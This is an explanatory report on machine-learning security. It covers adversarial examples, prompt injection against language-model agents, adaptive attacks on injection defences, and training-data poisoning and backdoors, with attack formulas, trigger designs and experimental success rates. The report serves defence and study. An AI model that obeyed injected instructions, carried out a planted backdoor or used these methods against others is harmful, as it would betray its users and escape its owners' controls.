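# Security flaws in machine-learning models, and how encryption and vulnerability inventories protect against them

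## What can be attacked in a machine-learning system

Machine-learning security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems built around machine-learning models, which are programs that get most of their behaviour from data. Programmers write a general procedure containing thousands of adjustable numbers, or billions in the largest systems, and a training process sets those numbers using examples. Spam filters, malware detectors, chatbots and the software that matches a face to a passport all work this way.

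Attacks on machine-learning systems date back to at least 2004, when researchers showed how to get messages past a learned spam filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first tampering with training data to a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and research then grew rapidly. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

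Owners protect machine-learning systems partly with encryption, which hides models and data from anyone without the right key. They also rely on public inventories, where researchers and vendors record known flaws so that others can check for them. Both protect only some parts of a system, so this report describes the parts first.

### From the training data to the answer

Before paying out benefits, a government agency might use a model to judge whether a selfie and the photograph on a driving licence show the same person.

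The training data for a face-matching model can be a collection of paired photographs, with each pair labeled "same person" or "different people". An attacker who can add pairs or change labels can change what the model learns. Other attackers may want to obtain the photographs, or only to find out whether a particular person is among them. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, collect much of their training text from the open web, so strangers write part of it.

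During training, software feeds the model a batch of labeled photographs, compares the model's scores with the labels, and adjusts all the model's numbers to reduce the error slightly. Each step replaces *w*, the model's numbers, with *w* − *η*∇*L(w)*, where *L(w)* is the error on the batch, ∇*L* is the slope of that error, and *η* is a small step size. An attacker who controls the training code, or a library it calls, can manipulate the resulting model without altering any photographs.

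The weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), they determine every answer the model gives, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The weights also contain traces of the training photographs, which remain even after the photographs are deleted.

Developers save a model's weights in a file to move the model to the machine where it will run. An attacker can copy that file or replace it with another. Some file formats can also hold code that runs as soon as the file is loaded, which can give the attacker control of the computer. Developers often round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites experiments in which this rounding triggered hidden behaviour.

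Serving software then loads the file, takes in requests and returns answers. Attackers may try to run their own code, read the photographs passing through, or slow the service down, as they would on any server. Finally, the user sees a result. Suppose the model returns a score of 0.91 and the agency's website accepts anything above 0.80. An impostor with no access to the system's internals only needs to get his own score above 0.80.

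The model is the learned part of the system. It runs inside a framework, general-purpose software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that trains and runs models of every kind. The framework in turn sits inside an application, here the agency's website. Different people have to repair flaws in each part. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, the public store from which Python programmers install software. Test builds of PyTorch needed a package with the same name from PyTorch's own store, but the installation tool installed the public one instead. The flaw was in how PyTorch was installed, not in any model. The fake package collected usernames, environment variables and files from home directories and sent them out.

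Flaws in an application can look like flaws in the model. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had an arithmetic component that could run arbitrary code through Python's `exec` command. The fix had to be made in the toolkit, because executing a language model's output unchecked is unsafe however much the model is retrained.

Applications built on language models can also be attacked through the text they send to the model. An application usually joins its own instructions, the user's question and perhaps some documents into one long text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security problems to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker who can write the data can try to insert instructions into it. They liken this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs part of a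 visitor's input as a command.

### What counts as harm

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it or made it work wrongly, and availability means that it works when people need it. Leaking a training photograph or stealing a weights file breaks confidentiality. Getting a system to accept an impostor's selfie breaks integrity. Anyone allowed to send queries can reduce availability by choosing inputs that make the model compute for as long as possible. An attacker who can run code on the server can break all three.

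Vassilev and colleagues keep this scheme with two changes. They classify both leaked data and leaked weights under "privacy", as machine-learning researchers usually do. For generative models, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the model's output. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may have leaked no secret and stayed online, so the three older properties describe this failure poorly.

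### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident

The inventories depend on keeping these four words apart, and a real case of face matching shows how.

A weakness is a type of mistake or property that can make systems open to attack. MITRE's *About CWE*, which introduces a public list of these types called the Common Weakness Enumeration, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in the right circumstances, help produce vulnerabilities. One example is a face matcher's tendency to accept some people in disguise, which is not specific to any one product.

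A vulnerability is a weakness in a specific product that an attacker can exploit. For example, ID.me, a company that checks identities for several US state employment agencies, ran a face recognition service that a man in a wig could get past. Some official definitions are broader. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists eighteen definitions, several of them nearly identical and one of them simply "the inability to withstand adversity". For conventional software, OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* also distinguishes types of weakness from flaws in specific products. A CWE number identifies the type, and a flaw in a specific product receives a CVE number once it is public, though people still dispute whether a trained model can have a CVE number.

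*Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an attack as any attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality, so an attack need not succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of other people to try to claim pandemic unemployment benefits.

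An incident is an event in which something goes wrong or nearly does. In 2022, according to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified through ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. NIST's entry *Computer Security Incident* includes both actual and potential harm, so on a strict reading many of the 80,000 failed attempts could also count as incidents. An incident can also happen without an attacker. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, gives the example of a model trained on medical transcripts that repeats a patient's words to an ordinary chatbot user.

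The fraudster in this case used no mathematics. Smith and Ingram argue that this is typical, and that for someone who already has access to a network, ordinary hacking of the AI component is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature. Official guides tend to leave out ordinary hacking. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, for instance, excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because conventional security measures already deal with that. This is reasonable for a guide, but a defence should cover both kinds of attack, because the owner loses the weights either way.

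### How much access the attacker has

An attacker with the least access can only send queries and see the system's decision. The impostor submits a selfie and learns "match" or "no match". He can still make progress, for example by starting with a picture the system accepts and gradually changing it towards the one he wants, checking at each step that it still passes, but each query reveals very little.

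Scores give an attacker much more information. If a new pair of glasses raises his score from 0.62 to 0.65, he knows that he is moving in the right direction long before he reaches 0.80. He can also change one pixel by a small amount *h* and divide the change in score by *h* to estimate how much that pixel matters. Because a photograph has so many pixels, practical methods change many of them at once to use fewer queries.

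An attacker who has the weights can compute the slope of the error exactly instead of estimating it. He does this on his own computer, so the agency's logs don't record it. The calculation is nearly the one used in training, except that he keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to increase the error, instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone this access.

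An attacker may be able to read a model's training data or write to it. Reading the data lets an attacker train a stand-in model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the real model. This succeeds often enough to be a standard method. Writing to the data lets an attacker change what the model learns. Having one kind of access does not imply having another. Someone who posts a web page that a developer later collects has added to the training data without ever seeing the model, and someone who downloads published weights may know nothing about the data behind them. With language models, an attacker may also control a document that the model reads while in use.

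Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker can do little more than send queries, and grey-box in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they use only interfaces open to any customer. Testers still use white-box attacks to measure the worst case, since a defence that depends on keeping the weights secret fails if they leak.

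### Why nobody can simply fix the faulty line

If a programmer writes "accept if the score is below 0.80" when she meant "above", she can change one word and fix the bug in every copy that installs the update. If the system wrongly accepts the man in the wig because he scores 0.83, the code has still multiplied, added and compared 0.83 with 0.80 correctly. No single weight is to blame either, because millions of weights each contributed a little to the score.

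The developer can retrain the model on pictures of people in wigs, but that also shifts weights that had nothing to do with wigs. The man's score may fall to 0.71 while the score of an impostor in heavy glasses rises from 0.78 to 0.82. A genuine customer who has just cut her hair may fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would also stop the man, but it would reject more genuine customers.

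Test results are also harder to interpret. A language model that picks its words partly at random can fail on an input in one run and pass on the same input in the next. A face matcher usually gives the same photograph the same score, but nobody can test every photograph, so testers can only estimate a failure rate here too. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per attempt, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A tester who runs 300 random trials without a failure can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Even a rate of one in a thousand would let about 80 impostors through in 80,000 attempts. These figures understate the risk, because attackers do not pick their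 inputs at random.

Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of generative AI in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research institute RAND. Most of the 31 classes of vulnerability they identify differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, and many can be only partly patched and can persist from one version of a model to the next. They recommend managing such flaws with safeguards and monitoring around the model, and testing with large numbers of varied trials. They acknowledge that some conventional systems also have weaknesses in their basic design that no patch removes.

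Vassilev and colleagues also contrast machine learning with cryptography. Widely used learning algorithms have no proof of security, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. The contrast is slightly overstated, because most encryption in daily use rests on the unproved assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. But cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker would have to do, which nobody can yet do for a task such as recognising a face.

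### The cryptography that protects the parts

Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to scramble information. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls the original information plaintext; the scrambled result is ciphertext. With a good method, ciphertext is useless to anyone without the key. The method can be public, and usually is.

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough for a weights file of hundreds of gigabytes, but both sides need a copy of the key, which has to be shared safely. Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Public-key encryption is much slower, so systems generally use it to set up a shared symmetric key and then encrypt the data with that key.

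A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one of a model's billion weights produces a completely different result. Comparing a file's hash with the published one therefore reveals whether the file has changed, unless an attacker has replaced both. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the model is safe, because the developer may have signed a model trained on corrupted data.

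Which protection applies depends on where the data is. A weights file on a disk is data at rest. A selfie on its way from a phone to the agency is in transit. While the processor compares the selfie with the licence photograph, the images and the weights are in use. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states, though it does not stop the man in the wig, whose selfie also travels over an encrypted connection. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary processor can multiply a weight by a pixel's brightness only if both numbers are readable. During the computation, they are unencrypted in the server's memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can copy them.

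## Inputs that make a model misbehave

An adversarial example is an input changed, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The man in the wig changed his whole appearance to get past a face matcher, but an attacker who can compute the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, can often get the same result with changes too small for a person to notice. Language models have a related flaw in that they may follow instructions a stranger has hidden in a document.

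### The attacker's problem

Take a photograph *x* with the correct label *y*. The attacker looks for a set of changes *δ*, one for each pixel value, that makes the model's error as large as possible. He also sets a limit *ε* on the size of each change, so that the picture still looks the same to a person:

maximise *L(x + δ, y)* over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast approximate answer. They computed the slope of the error for every pixel value, then moved each value by the full *ε* in whichever direction raised the error:

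*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

This method takes a single slope calculation. On images of handwritten digits, with brightness from 0 to 1 and *ε* set at 0.25, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

The one-step method assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole distance. The iterated form instead moves each value by a fraction of *ε*, brings any value that is more than *ε* from the original back within that limit, recalculates the slope and repeats. This takes one slope calculation per step and usually finds a larger error than the one-step method. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterated form to work by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016.

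### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by *ε*, every change raises the score. With *n* features and an average absolute weight of *m*, the score rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*.

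Suppose a model has 10,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.01, and an attacker moves each feature by 0.02. The score shifts by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice. If the model uses the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, a shift from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27 to 73 per cent. The same attack on a model with only 100 such features would shift the score by 0.02.

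Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If all 10,000 weights are equally large, random changes of 0.02 typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. So a model can handle grainy photographs well and still fail on adversarial examples. Training on noise doesn't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered digits, the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples.

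Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite, as the networks' output changed slope more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear case proves that adversarial examples can arise from a large number of features alone, but it does not fully explain them in deep networks. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists the failure to detect or handle such inputs as CWE-1039.

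### Attacks without the weights

An attack developed on a stand-in model often also works on the real one, because models trained separately on similar data tend to make some of the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network and one trained to resist attack. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6 per cent of the time, and examples made on the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9 per cent of the time.

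Testers also use transfer. One defence listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, classified 71.28 per cent of images correctly under the standard attacks. The figure fell to 64.20 per cent when testers added an attack computed on the model that the defence was based on. The defence had made its own slopes less useful to an attacker looking for mistakes, but it had not removed all of those mistakes.

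Attackers can also rely on queries alone. They can estimate slopes from scores, or make random changes and keep those that bring the score closer to what they want. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, describes its standard test, AutoAttack, as a mixture of attacks that use the weights and attacks that only send queries. The query-only part exposes weaknesses in some models whose slopes are misleading. One defence on the leaderboard scored 18.50 per cent at first, but 7.40 per cent after testers ran more attacks, including 30 restarts of the query-only one.

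### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst version of each photograph within the limit:

minimise over *w* the average of [ maximum over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *L(w, x + δ, y)* ]

At each training step, the software attacks a batch of photographs using the model's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked versions. If the attack takes ten steps, each batch needs about eleven slope calculations instead of one. Training with only the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

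The method offers no guarantee, because the software only searches for the worst version of each photograph, and a better search may find one that training missed.

RobustBench gives the best picture of how well defences work. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The test runs AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists. In April 2026 the leading model correctly classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images and 73.71 per cent of attacked ones. An undefended model on the same leaderboard scored 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and zero under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still ranked the same model first. On the harder CIFAR-100 test, which has a hundred classes,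 the top RobustBench entry scored 75.22 per cent on unaltered images and 42.66 per cent under attack.

The drop of about one point in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 understates the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because the leading robust model is much larger than the undefended one and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, the best of which reached 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the test. About half of those matches were only approximate, but exact matches gave a similar range of 4.0 to 14.0 points. A face matcher that lost 4 points would get another 40,000 decisions wrong in every million.

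A robustness score also applies only to the limit at which it was measured. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with a standard form of adversarial training classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly at a limit of 8 steps, 22 per cent at 16 and 11 per cent at 32. These figures don't measure robustness to a wig, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

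### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does come with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If *p* is above one half, no change to the photograph shorter than

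*r* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee reaches 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. It holds because moving the photograph a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little. The old and new clouds overlap so much that only a limited share of the votes can change.

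The software has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. It also covers less than it may seem to, because moving all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255 produces a change of length 1.74, far outside the 0.64 in the example. The owner can widen the guarantee by adding more noise, but noise hides detail and so lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Running the model hundreds or thousands of times for each answer also takes a lot of computation.

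RobustBench's documentation cites a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues that developed this method as an example of a defence with a provable guarantee. However, the leaderboard ranks models by measured robustness and includes very few with proofs. One of these uses a different technique and has a proven accuracy of 32.24 per cent under attack, with only 44.73 per cent on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from the network's small size.

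### Instructions hidden in text

Attacks on language models have no natural equivalent of *ε*. The attacker only needs to write something the model will act on, and his changes don't have to be small.

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text himself, perhaps to get a chatbot to ignore its owner's rules. In indirect prompt injection, he puts it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. Cisco, which helped write NIST's 2025 guide, describes this as delivery through a third-party channel. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt injection" only for text from a third party, and calls it a jailbreak when users themselves try to get round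 a model's safeguards.

Indirect injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as an email account or a payment system. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant for help with an online PDF, which contains hidden instructions that make the assistant delete the user's messages. Injection can also do harm when the model has no tools. For example, some researchers have hidden requests for favourable reviews in their papers, in case a language model reviewed them.

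### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers solved it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database the structure of the command first and the visitor's input afterwards, so the database never reads the input as part of the command.

That works because SQL has a strict grammar. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data. A language model reads one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates each new token from those before it. Developers can put markers around a document and train the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how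 to treat them. Nothing in the calculation prevents the document from influencing what the model does next, and the model could not summarise the document without that influence.

Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither careful prompting nor further training reliably made models separate instructions from data. These results concern existing models and don't rule out a better future design. MITRE lists this failure as CWE-1427.

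### Why defences that pass fixed tests often fail

*PIArena* (2026) divides defences into two groups. Prevention-based defences try, for example through training, to keep the model on the user's task even when its input contains an injection. Detection-based defences try to spot the injection.

Developers long tested both against fixed collections of attacks. One of the best known, AgentDojo, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues write that by mid-2025, attacks of this kind no longer succeeded against the leading models.

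*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how each one worked and adapted to it. These attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The study allowed a great deal of computing power and tested the defences on different benchmarks, so its results can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that the earlier figures mostly measured resistance to a known list of attacks.

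Image classifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent on RobustBench's standard test, enough for first place, until an attack designed around it cut the figure to 73.10. Bunzel's comparison still uses the higher number and calls the model the most robust. RobustBench invites such adaptive tests, but according to its FAQ, they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them.

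Newer language models resist injected instructions better, but how much better depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 artificial scenarios in which the injected text asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. Their automated attacker ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

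| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts, up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario against three weaker Gemini attackers, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect score.

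Kurakin and colleagues obtained these results with the Gemini models' external defences switched off. A model might also refuse a harmful action more often than a harmless one. In a smaller test, they left Gemini 3.6 Flash's external defences on and used a different attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The tasks and the attacker both changed, so the comparison can't show how much the external defences contributed.

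Repeated attempts can defeat a model that resists most single attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

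### Limiting what an injection can reach

Other designs limit what the agent can do if an injection gets through. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action against fixed rules before carrying it out. For example, after an assistant reads a PDF from a stranger, the software could block the assistant from deleting or sending email until the user approves, even if text in the PDF caused the model to request either action.

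Narisetty and colleagues compare several such systems. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, then checks those labels whenever the agent uses a tool. Its developers reported no successful injections of the kinds it was designed to stop. It completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions, and its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

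Those results also come from fixed tests, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. The adaptive attack's success rate was no higher, at 2.6 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they used one handwritten attack pattern and a model far less capable than current ones. They say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to get round than detectors, and leave stronger attacks for later work.

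Even perfectly enforced rules would leave gaps. They depend on correct labels, and a user who pastes a stranger's text into his own request makes that text look trusted. Narisetty and colleagues find that most of these systems are better at blocking unauthorised actions than at stopping leaks through indirect routes. Rules about tools can't stop a paper containing injected instructions from getting a favourable review, because the harm is in the text the model writes. And if a user asks the agent to pay an invoice on which someone has changed the account number, a rule that permits payments will let the payment through.

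### What a check measures

A tester measures an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs and its accuracy under attack. The second figure means little unless the tester also reports the largest change allowed to an input (*ε*), how they measured the size of a change, and which attacks they used.

*AutoDojo* (2026) evaluates agents with three rates. Attack success is the share of injection cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Clean utility is the share of the user's tasks it completes when there is no injection, and utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one. The utility rates are needed because a useless agent that refused to use any tool would still block every attempt to misuse one.

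For each scenario, the tester should also record how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker could see, and whether the attacker knew the defence and could adapt to it. The tester should run enough trials to support the reported rates and repeat the test each time the model is retrained.

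## Flaws planted during training

Adversarial examples and prompt injection work on models that their developers trained in good faith. An attacker who can change the training data or the weights can plant a flaw before anyone uses the model. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for tampering with the training data.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers just want to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen share of the text used to train language models, then measured the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

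Δ ≈ *C εᵃ*

where *ε* is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Developers have a fair chance of noticing this attack, because the damage shows up on ordinary text. It also takes a larger share of the data than a backdoor does.

Other attackers want one particular wrong answer, such as a match between their own selfie and one victim's licence. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this on language models by planting discussion posts in their training text that favoured one of two rival entities. When the posts made up 0.1 per cent of the text, a model with 65 million weights preferred the favoured entity 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent for a clean model. The skew affects anyone who asks the question, so a tester could notice it, but only by thinking to ask that question.

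A backdoor is harder to find. It is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

### How a backdoor works

Suppose an attacker can add photographs to the training data of the benefits agency's face matcher. He chooses a trigger, say a small yellow sticker on a glasses frame. He takes a few hundred pairs of photographs, where each pair shows two different people, adds the sticker to the selfie in each pair, and labels the pairs "same person".

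During training, these pairs produce large errors because the faces don't match. The sticker is the only thing the pairs have in common, so the software can reduce the errors by strengthening the weights that respond to it. Ordinary photographs do little to reverse this. In a linear model, each photograph changes a weight in proportion to the feature that the weight multiplies. That feature is zero in a photograph without the sticker, so the photograph doesn't change the weight.

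The agency then tests the model on photographs without stickers, and the model performs as well as a clean one. Months later, an impostor puts on the glasses and scores 0.97.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, ran a similar experiment on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. They argue that, in the poisoned images alone, either the patch or the shape of the digit could have accounted for the label 7, and that the clean images ruled out the shape.

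Early backdoor attacks such as BadNets targeted image classifiers, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). Attacks on language models first used specific words as triggers, then writing styles and sentence structures. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. A defender who looks only for unusual strings of text would miss these triggers.

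### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text to plant. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested a fixed number of documents instead.

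In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random places. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

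According to Anthropic, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

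A hundred documents were not enough for any model. With 250, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while the largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016 per cent, about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035 per cent, about 22 times as large.

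"Near-constant" describes the results for 500 documents better than those for 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model had the highest share of poisoned data but the weakest backdoor. Anthropic's chart shows a rise of about 240 for that model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest.

The study did not show that 250 documents can make a model do something useful to a criminal, because gibberish can make a service fail but doesn't steal data or run commands. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee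 that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

### What later experiments found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. They poisoned about 500,000 documents, 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token training set, then put the models through three stages of clean training.

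Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, which mentioned that the trigger calls for the command. In one version the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a victim's machine. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. After all the clean training, the attack worked on 13.1 per cent of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. A success rate as low as 8 per cent per run could produce the highest figure. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts for the largest model.

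The researchers then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the rare string as the trigger. The attack still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the trigger and none without it, but this was a single training run. They did not test the more worrying case, the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment also can't show whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text.

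*SilentCall* (2026) separated the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Across 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, whatever their share.

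*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite for poison intended to make a model bring up Catholicism. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible reason for the difference is that clean examples contradict a general habit but not a backdoor whose trigger they lack.

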